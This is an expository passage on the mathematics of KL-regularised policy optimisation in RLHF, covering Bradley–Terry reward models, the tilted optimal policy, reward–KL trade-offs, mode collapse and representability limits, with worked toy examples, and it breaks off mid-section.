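# The theory of KL-regularised policy optimisation in RLHF

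## The two stages of RLHF and the quantities they use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, in two stages. Developers first ask people which of several answers to the same question is best, and fit a scoring function, the reward model, to their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the second stage is therefore called KL-regularised policy optimisation.

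The two-stage procedure is indirect, because human preferences enter it only through the comparisons, and developers could fit the language model to those directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the language model during training cannot create any. Yet the two-stage procedure has usually produced better models, and explaining why requires knowing exactly what each stage computes.

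### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it produces a response y one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

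Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a distribution π a policy, because it gives the probability of each action in each situation. In RLHF the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is much simpler than the usual setting, because one prompt and one response make a complete episode and the reward is a single number for the entire response. Most of the theory can therefore treat a policy as a distribution over whole responses and ignore individual tokens.

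RLHF starts from a model that has already been trained. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the KL penalty measures distance from it.

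### Stage one: fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y to a prompt x. Developers commonly build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

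Labellers do not always agree. In that project they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a useful model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a positive strength s, and that a judge picks the first of two responses with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, s = exp(r), gives

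P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function and the prompt x is the same throughout. The difference between two rewards is thus the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one response to the other. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

To fit r, developers minimise the logistic loss

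−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all the comparisons, where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. If the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts it behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Apart from the size of the network that computes r, this is ordinary logistic regression.

Only differences between rewards enter the loss. Add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to one prompt, and each difference becomes

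(r(x, y_w) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_l) + c(x)) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another don't show which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Ouyang and colleagues chose a constant that made the scores of the human-written demonstrations average zero. The scale of the rewards can't be changed as freely, because doubling every reward doubles every difference and turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

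The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient approximation that can fail badly when the comparisons come from many people. Suppose a third of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score per response can reproduce this cycle. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not a reasonable assumption for data pooled across raters, but they adopt it for most of their analysis, as most of the theory does.

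### Stage two: maximising reward minus a penalty

With r fixed, developers train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself produces, over the prompts in the training set. The second is the penalty, where

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

again averaged over prompts. The penalty weight β is a positive number that the developers choose. With a large β the policy stays near the reference, and with a small one it can go far in pursuit of reward. Adding c(x) to all the rewards of one prompt again makes no difference, since it raises the average reward of every policy by the same amount. Doubling the rewards does matter: it has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

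The penalty is needed because of how the reward model is trained in the first stage. Labellers compared responses that came mostly from the supervised model, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores other kinds of text. Even on familiar kinds of text, its accuracy is modest. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. A policy that maximised the reward model's score without the penalty would drift towards responses that the model overrates.

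Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the formula to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, and credited the KL constraint to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, so the loss was the direct extension of the Bradley–Terry loss. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged style alone. Ouyang and colleagues used the same objective for InstructGPT, with the supervised model as reference, and in one variant added a term that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text. The formula is now also used without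 human judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks an answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, optimises exactly this combination of average reward and KL penalty.

Practice varies on whether to keep the KL penalty when rewards are verifiable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still includes the KL term in its generic objective, while *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the penalised objective as standard but mostly sets the KL coefficient β to zero. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because training runs have grown longer and a checked answer is harder to exploit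 than a learned score. The theory of the penalised objective applies only when β is above zero.

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) in the penalty is a sum of one log-ratio per token. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, implementations usually apply each token's share of the penalty at that token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

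### KL divergence in its two directions

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two stages use it in different directions. For distributions P and Q over the same set of responses,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over y of P(y) log( P(y)/Q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q), weighted by the first distribution, P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty KL(π‖π_ref) is a reverse KL because the trained policy comes first, whereas a forward KL puts the data distribution first and the model second.

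Take one prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a trained policy π gives them (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). With natural logarithms, the terms of the two sums are:

| Response | π_ref | π | Term in KL(π‖π_ref) | Term in KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.039 | 1.956 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 0.01 | −0.034 | 1.020 |
| y₃ | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.557 | −0.318 |
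| Sum | | | 1.48 | 2.66 |

Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from y₃, to which π assigns far more probability than the reference does. The responses y₁ and y₂ contribute almost nothing, because their terms are weighted by their probabilities under π, which are tiny. The forward KL comes entirely from y₁ and y₂, because π assigns them much less probability than the reference does. If π gave y₁ zero probability, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would stay finite.

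This is why the RLHF penalty discourages a policy from putting probability where the reference has little. If a policy always gives the same response y, its penalty is log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 0.69 for y₁, 1.61 for y₃, and 6.91 for a response to which the reference gives probability 0.001. The penalty would be infinite for a response with zero probability under the reference, though ordinary language models give every string of tokens some small probability. A weakness of the penalty is that it only mildly discourages collapse onto one fairly common response. Over these three responses, it cannot exceed 1.61, however narrow the policy becomes.

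Forward KL is the quantity behind maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model to data. Split the logarithm of the ratio in two:

KL(data‖model) = sum of data(y) log data(y) − sum of data(y) log model(y).

The first sum depends only on the data. The second, with its minus sign, is the average negative log-likelihood of the data under the model. A model that minimises the forward KL therefore also maximises the probability of the observed data. Suppose ten observed responses contain y₁ five times, y₂ three times and y₃ twice. Their log-likelihood is −10.30 under a model with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and −36.88 under one with (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The gap of 26.6 is ten times the forward KL in the table.

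Supervised fine-tuning is maximum likelihood estimation on written responses, so it minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. Swamy and colleagues explain that stage one of RLHF is also maximum likelihood estimation, but on preference labels. For each pair of responses, it minimises the forward KL from the labellers' actual choices to the choice probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model with reward r.

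### A toy problem, and two constraints to keep apart

Let the three responses now have rewards (0, 1, 2), and set β = 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, labellers prefer y₃ to y₁ 88% of the time, and y₂ to y₁ or y₃ to y₂ 73% of the time. The response that people like best is the one that the reference policy produces least, so reward and penalty pull in opposite directions. Four candidate policies compare as follows:

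| Policy | Average reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the reference | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.30 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 1.97 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 1.82 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

At β = 1, the policy that always gives y₃, the best-liked response, scores lower than the unchanged policy, and a moderate shift towards y₃ scores higher than both. At β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect, and always giving y₃ scores highest of the three. The exact optimum, known as the tilted policy, has a closed form.

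The theory uses two easily confused constraints on the policy. The first is that the policy should stay close to the reference policy. The objective encourages this through the KL penalty, which a training run has to estimate from sampled responses. The second is that the policy should be optimal for some simple reward once the KL penalty is included. Swamy and colleagues propose that this second constraint explains why two-stage training works. If stage one tends to find a simple reward model, stage two reaches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent.

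The toy problem shows that neither constraint implies the other. Here, a reward counts as simple if it changes by equal steps from y₁ to y₂ to y₃. The reward (0, 10, 20) is therefore as simple as (0, 1, 2), but its optimal policy at β = 1 gives y₃ more than 99.9% of the probability, which is about as far from the reference as a policy can get. The policy (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) is very near the reference, with a KL of 0.04, but no reward with equal steps makes it optimal. Developers can keep the policy closer to the reference by raising β. Swamy and colleagues know of no way to restrict the policy to those that are optimal for simple rewards except the two-stage procedure, which learns a relatively simple reward model and then optimises a policy against it.

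## The policy that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty

In the toy problem at β = 1, the best of the four candidate policies was (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The best of all possible policies is close to it, at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). We can compute it directly by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by the total so that the results add up to one. This is called the tilted policy because the exponential factor tilts the reference towards high reward. The derivation of this formula also gives the exact amount by which any other policy falls short of the maximum objective value.

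### Deriving the optimum

The objective is an average over prompts, and an unrestricted policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. Let q be any distribution over responses to that prompt. Its score is

J(q) = sum over y of q(y) r(y) − β × sum over y of q(y) log( q(y)/π_ref(y) ).

Take −β outside both sums:

J(q) = −β × sum of q(y) [ log( q(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

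Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator:

J(q) = −β × sum of q(y) log( q(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The sum would now be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one. They add up to the partition function,

Z = sum over y of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

and dividing them by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π*_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

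Each denominator is therefore Z π*_r(y). The factor Z is the same for every response, so its logarithm comes out of the sum, leaving

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π*_r).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero only when q is the tilted policy. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum, with a score of β log Z. Every other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. In the toy problem, the optimal score is 1.027. The reference policy has a divergence of 0.327 from the optimum and scores 0.700, and the policy that always gives y₃ has a divergence of 0.637 and scores 0.391.

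Dymetman proves the identity the same way in the paper on binary rewards, and notes that it can also be used to rank the policies in any restricted set. This matters when a network can't represent the tilted policy.

The formula needs Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that it always is when there are finitely many responses or the reward has an upper bound. For a language model, a cap on response length is enough. Without a cap, Z can be infinite. Suppose the reference produces a response of n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ and the reward is n. The terms of Z are then (exp(1/β)/2)ⁿ, and their sum is infinite for any β below 1.44. No best policy then exists, because favouring ever longer responses raises the score without limit.

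If π_ref(y) is zero, so is π*_r(y), whatever the reward. The identity still holds for a policy that gives such a response positive probability, because both sides are then minus infinity, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes for bounded rewards. The derivation does not require y to be text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it both to the outputs of generative models and to the random noise from which they produce them.

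The formula doesn't give developers a model they can run, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Training moves a model towards the tilted policy without computing Z.

### The toy problem at three penalty weights

At β = 1, the factors exp(r) for the rewards (0, 1, 2) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal policy. The table repeats the calculation for β = 2 and β = 0.5.

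| β | Z | Optimal policy | Average reward | KL(π*_r‖π_ref) | Optimal score, β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.538 | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) | 1.028 | 0.084 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 2.793 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 13.636 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |

The optimal score always lies between the reference policy's average reward (0.70 here) and the highest reward (2 here). It approaches the average reward as β grows and the highest reward as β shrinks.

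Dividing one response's probability by another's cancels Z and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

π*_r(y₁)/π*_r(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β ).

A reward gap of Δ thus multiplies the reference odds by exp(Δ/β). The reference policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₃ are in the ratio 5 to 2, so the odds of y₃ against y₁ start at 0.4. The reward of y₃ is higher by 2, which multiplies these odds by 7.39 at β = 1, giving 2.96, and by 54.6 at β = 0.5, giving 21.8. Two responses with the same reward keep their reference odds at every β.

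The rule also gives the penalty weight β at which a better but rarer response becomes as likely as a worse but more common one. This β equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds. For y₃ and y₁, it is 2/log(2.5), or about 2.18. With a larger β, the optimal policy still gives the worst response more often than the best one.

### The trade-off between reward and KL

Developers could set a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of choosing a penalty weight, and look for the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. The tilted policies solve this problem too. Suppose the limit is 0.323, the KL divergence of the optimal policy at β = 1. At that weight, average reward minus KL divergence is at most 1.027 for any policy. Any policy within the limit therefore has an average reward of at most 1.027 + 0.323 = 1.350, which the tilted policy achieves.

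The same argument works at every β. Lowering β from a very large value to nearly zero traces out the curve of the highest reward attainable at each KL. In the toy problem, KL limits of 0.084, 0.323 and 0.915 correspond to β values of 2, 1 and 0.5. A limit of 1.61 or more has no matching β, because it permits the policy that always gives y₃. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) starts from the hard limit and derives the tilted policy, with β as the Lagrange multiplier. Near the optimum for a given β, a small increase in KL raises the highest attainable reward by about β times that increase.

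The constrained and penalised forms have the same solutions, but they behave differently when the reward changes. A fixed limit caps the KL divergence whatever the reward. With a fixed β, a reward model that spreads its scores more widely moves the policy further from the reference.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the height of the curve. Applying the identity for J to the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, gives its average reward as β log Z − β KL(π_ref‖π*_r). The tilted policy's average reward is β log Z + β KL(π*_r‖π_ref). Subtracting the first from the second gives

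reward gain = β [ KL(π*_r‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*_r) ].

In the toy problem at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.323 and 0.327, and their sum is the gain of 0.650.

The curve can be estimated before any training from responses sampled from the reference and scored by the reward model, because the tilted policy is the reference with each response reweighted by exp(r/β)/Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimate of the gain usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though it took more at small β, where a few high-reward samples dominate. They compared training and sampling methods with the curve on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful requests safely with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the curve throughout.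 PPO (the standard RLHF training algorithm), GRPO and DPO fell well below it at every KL tested, even after a search over training settings.

DPO's shortfall is less surprising than that of PPO and GRPO, because DPO does not train on the reward model used to evaluate it. PPO and GRPO both train on that reward with a KL penalty. The tilted policy maximises this objective, but on these tasks both methods fell noticeably short of it. Using best-of-N instead takes a lot of compute, since matching the curve at high KL required nearly 10,000 responses per prompt.

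### Right-or-wrong rewards

With verifiable rewards of 1 or 0, everything depends on one number, the share A of correct answers that the base model already gives. (The base model is the reference policy here.) Dymetman gives the formulas. The partition function is

Z = (1 − A) + A exp(1/β),

and the share of correct answers under the tilted policy is

μ = A exp(1/β) / Z.

In terms of odds, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). Solving for β gives the weight that reaches a chosen accuracy:

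β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1 − μ) ) − log( A/(1 − A) ) ].

The price in KL is that of moving a coin from probability A to probability μ:

KL(π*_r‖π_ref) = μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − A) ).

To get 90% correct answers, the weight and the price are as follows.

| Base model's accuracy | β needed for 90% | KL at 90% | KL in the limit of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
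| 90% | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

The weight that raises one base model's accuracy from 10% to 90% would raise another's from 50% to 98.8%. Dymetman concludes that holding β fixed across base models makes experiments hard to compare, and that a target accuracy is easier to interpret. The same problem arises within a single training run, where one β covers easy and hard prompts. The optimal policy barely changes on prompts that the base model nearly always gets right, but changes much more on prompts that the base model gets right half the time.

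As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. This filtered model keeps the base model's odds between any two correct answers, and its KL from the base model is −log A, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. If y₂ and y₃ are the correct answers in the toy problem, the limit is (0, 0.6, 0.4).

When β is exactly zero, the filtered model is no longer the only optimum. Every policy that gives only correct answers gets a perfect score, including one that always repeats the same answer. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model, but only by comparing each policy with the base model, and the difference in score between two policies that are always correct shrinks in proportion to β.

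### Why the optimum can lack diversity

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective itself causes this, so better optimisation or more computing power wouldn't help. They use the rule for odds to show why. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one, and lowering β doesn't change this. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), concludes that under common settings the optimum tends to concentrate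 on a single high-reward region.

The first effect is especially troubling when rewards come from people who disagree. If 55% of judges prefer one of two responses, the Bradley–Terry model gives that response a reward 0.20 higher than the other's. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces them in the proportion 55 to 45, matching the split among the judges. At β = 0.1 the majority's response rises to 88%, and at β = 0.01 the minority's almost disappears.

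Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, observed a related narrowing in real models. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural-value question, such as individualism over collectivism, then tested which side the models took by default and whether they could still argue the other side on request. The favoured side became dominant by default. With both RLHF and DPO, a weaker penalty made the models worse at adopting the other side when instructed to, at a fixed number of training steps. The tilted policy doesn't predict that the models would lose this ability. It sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, so training on neutral prompts need not change the answers to prompts that ask for the opposite view. The loss has to come from the network's shared parameters.

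*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum. But a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies the theorem, and no user will ever see a response that unlikely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward term causes collapse and the penalty only limits it. This is compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, since a heavier penalty does move the optimum back towards the reference. They argue that the weights people use are too small to do so.

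The word "collapse" overstates their claim about equal rewards. They count a policy as diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability. The limit (0, 0.6, 0.4) is diverse by that standard, but if the base model prefers one correct answer by a thousand to one, the optimum is not, even though its imbalance is the same as the base model's. The optimum is also more likely than the base model to give at least one correct answer in any number of attempts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed. It therefore can't account for the trained models, noted by Dymetman, that do worse than their base model when given many attempts.

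An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters to produce 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. Across a range of penalty weights, all runs but one ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which the base model already preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's odds between the two. Unless those odds were already extreme, the loss of variety must have come from the training process rather than the objective.

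Their remedy changes the rewards so that the optimum treats all good responses alike. It picks as an anchor the good response z that the reference produces most often, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ).

The added term exactly cancels the reference's preference for z. If y₂ and y₃ count as good in the toy problem, y₂ is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while y₃ gets 1.405. At β = 1 the optimum becomes (0.235, 0.383, 0.383). However, y₃ no longer benefits from being better than y₂, so the method suits tasks where any answer above a threshold will do. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with the changed reward produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended questions, where the number of distinct answers was 4.1, compared with 3.9 for a standard algorithm. That difference is within the margin of error.

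Reversing the direction of the KL penalty is a more familiar suggestion, because practitioners associate forward KL with covering many possibilities. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes them add up to one. In the toy problem at β = 1 this gives (0.212, 0.222, 0.566), slightly more concentrated on y₃ than the usual optimum. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference odds.

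### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Here the reference policy is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood.

A likelihood is a probability and can't exceed 1, so they assume that rewards are never positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this and leaves the optimum unchanged. The toy rewards become (−2, −1, 0), and at β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. These can be used as acceptance probabilities in a procedure that draws a response from the reference, keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise draws again. The procedure keeps 38% of draws, and the kept responses follow the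 distribution (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

Let O be the event that a draw passes this test. With the shifted rewards, its overall probability P(O) is the partition function Z. For any policy q that gives every response some probability,

log P(O) = log [ sum of q(y) × π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y) ]

≥ sum of q(y) log [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y) ] = J(q)/β.

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is an evidence lower bound, and maximising it over q is variational inference. The gap between the two sides is KL(q‖π*_r), the same term as in the identity for J. RLHF's second stage is therefore variational inference, with the language model as the approximate posterior. Korbak and colleagues derive the bound for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for any β.

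The penalty weight β controls how strongly the evidence counts. Setting β = 0.5 squares each likelihood, which is the same as updating on the same evidence twice at β = 1. Both give (0.037, 0.163, 0.801). A heavy penalty corresponds to a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes.

How meaningful the evidence is depends on the reward. If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted policy at β = 1 is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A Bradley–Terry reward has no such interpretation. No labeller observed the event O, and the likelihood of 0.135 for y₁ is the odds that a judge would prefer y₁ to y₃.

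Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone produces a degenerate policy that gives only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Korbak and colleagues infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution. The identity for J makes the two descriptions equivalent whenever β is above zero, so it doesn't settle which framework is right. The distribution-matching view is useful in practice because it separates two failures, choosing a bad target and approximating a good one badly.

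They also concede that their account is little help in choosing β, and that it doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during RLHF training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the tilted policies follow this pattern exactly if rewards under the reference are normally distributed. If their variance is σ², tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the KL. This is at best a partial explanation, because real rewards aren't normally distributed and a training run at a single β need not pass through the optima for other values.

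The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists know the tilted policy as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and probability theorists know the expression for its optimal value as the Gibbs variational principle. Dymetman recounts that, in control theory, Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 independently found that optimal controls take this form when the cost of control is a KL divergence, and that Ziebart derived the case of a uniform reference in 2010. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered the result. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues showed in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that KL-penalised training amounts to matching a target distribution. A year later, Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to derive DPO.

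## Fitting that optimum into the policies a model can represent

The tilted policy is the best of all distributions over responses, but developers can only choose among the policies their network can represent, called the policy class Π. If the tilted policy lies outside Π, training can at best find the member of Π with the smallest KL divergence to the tilted policy. Suppose the network in the toy problem must always give y₂ and y₃ probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2. The best policy at β = 1 is then (0.198, 0.481, 0.321) instead of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), and the score drops from 1.027 to 0.927.

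### The second stage as a projection

For one prompt, the score of any policy is β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. Averaging over prompts gives

J(π) = β × average of log Z(x) − β × average of KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*_r(·|x) ).

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximising J over Π means minimising the second average over Π. The minimiser, π̂, is the reverse-KL projection of the tilted policy onto Π.

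This is Lemma 2.1 of Swamy and colleagues. They state it for β = 1 with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy. They extend it to any reference policy in an appendix. For simplicity, they assume that the minimiser is unique. If there are several minimisers, the same argument shows that the policies with the highest score are exactly those with the smallest divergence.

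An unrestricted policy could reach β × average of log Z(x), so the value lost to the restriction is

J(π*_r) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π*_r),

again averaged over prompts. This is zero only if π̂ is the tilted policy itself, so the projection is lossless exactly when the tilted policy belongs to Π.

If Π contains the reference policy, the loss can't exceed β KL(π_ref‖π*_r), because the reference is a candidate. In the toy problem this bound is 0.327 at β = 1 and about 0.03 at β = 10. When β is large, the architecture hardly affects the score, since the tilted policy is close to the reference.

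### Classes that contain the tilted policy

The simplest lossless class is an unrestricted table, with a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. It contains every policy, including the tilted one. A policy class that generates responses token by token also contains every policy if the next-token probabilities can depend freely on the whole preceding text, because any distribution over responses factors into such probabilities. The class becomes restricted when one network of limited size has to compute all of these probabilities.

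A much smaller class can also be lossless if it suits the reward. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numerical features of a response, such as its length or the number of errors in it. A log-linear policy has the form

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Z_θ(x),

where θ holds one weight per feature and Z_θ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, r = w·φ, then setting θ = w/β gives exactly the tilted policy. In the toy problem, one feature with values (0, 1, 2) is enough for the reward (0, 1, 2), at any β.

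Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyse such a class in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and give the policy the same features. They prove that, under their assumptions, every point where the gradient of the training objective is zero has the same objective value, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a worse local optimum. The assumptions therefore remove the limits of the policy class and one of the main difficulties of optimisation. However, their policies are hard to use for actual text because Z_θ is as intractable as Z.

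### Why transformers carry no such guarantee

A transformer does a limited amount of computation before it outputs each token. To match the tilted policy, it must compute next-token probabilities that account for the rewards of all possible continuations, and that can be far harder than scoring a finished response.

Suppose a prompt contains a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, and a response lists a value for each variable. The reward is 1 if the values satisfy the formula, which a short program can check, and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each value by a fair coin flip, so if the formula has a solution, the policy samples one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so once exp(1/β) reaches 2ⁿ, at least half its responses are solutions. For 30 variables, this takes a β of about 0.048. A transformer that represented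 this policy could find a solution by writing n tokens. Finding one is the satisfiability problem, which no known algorithm solves in time polynomial in n.

Lin and colleagues gave a general result of this kind in 2021. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) summarises it as showing that some next-token probabilities take more than polynomial computation and are NP-hard even to approximate. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) concludes that a model that writes token by token may need to be much slower or much larger. Dymetman says researchers suspect a problem even with very simple checks, such as whether a response contains a particular word.

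These results concern worst cases, and nobody can compute β KL(π̂‖π*_r) for a large language model and a realistic reward, so they don't show that any particular fine-tuning run has a lossy projection. But there is no reason to assume the loss is zero. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that theoretical work commonly assumes the optimum can be represented, and that this assumption often fails in practice.

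### When the model must tie two responses together

The class in which y₂ and y₃ keep the ratio 3 to 2 is small enough to solve by hand. Every policy in it has the form

π = (1 − m, 0.6m, 0.4m),

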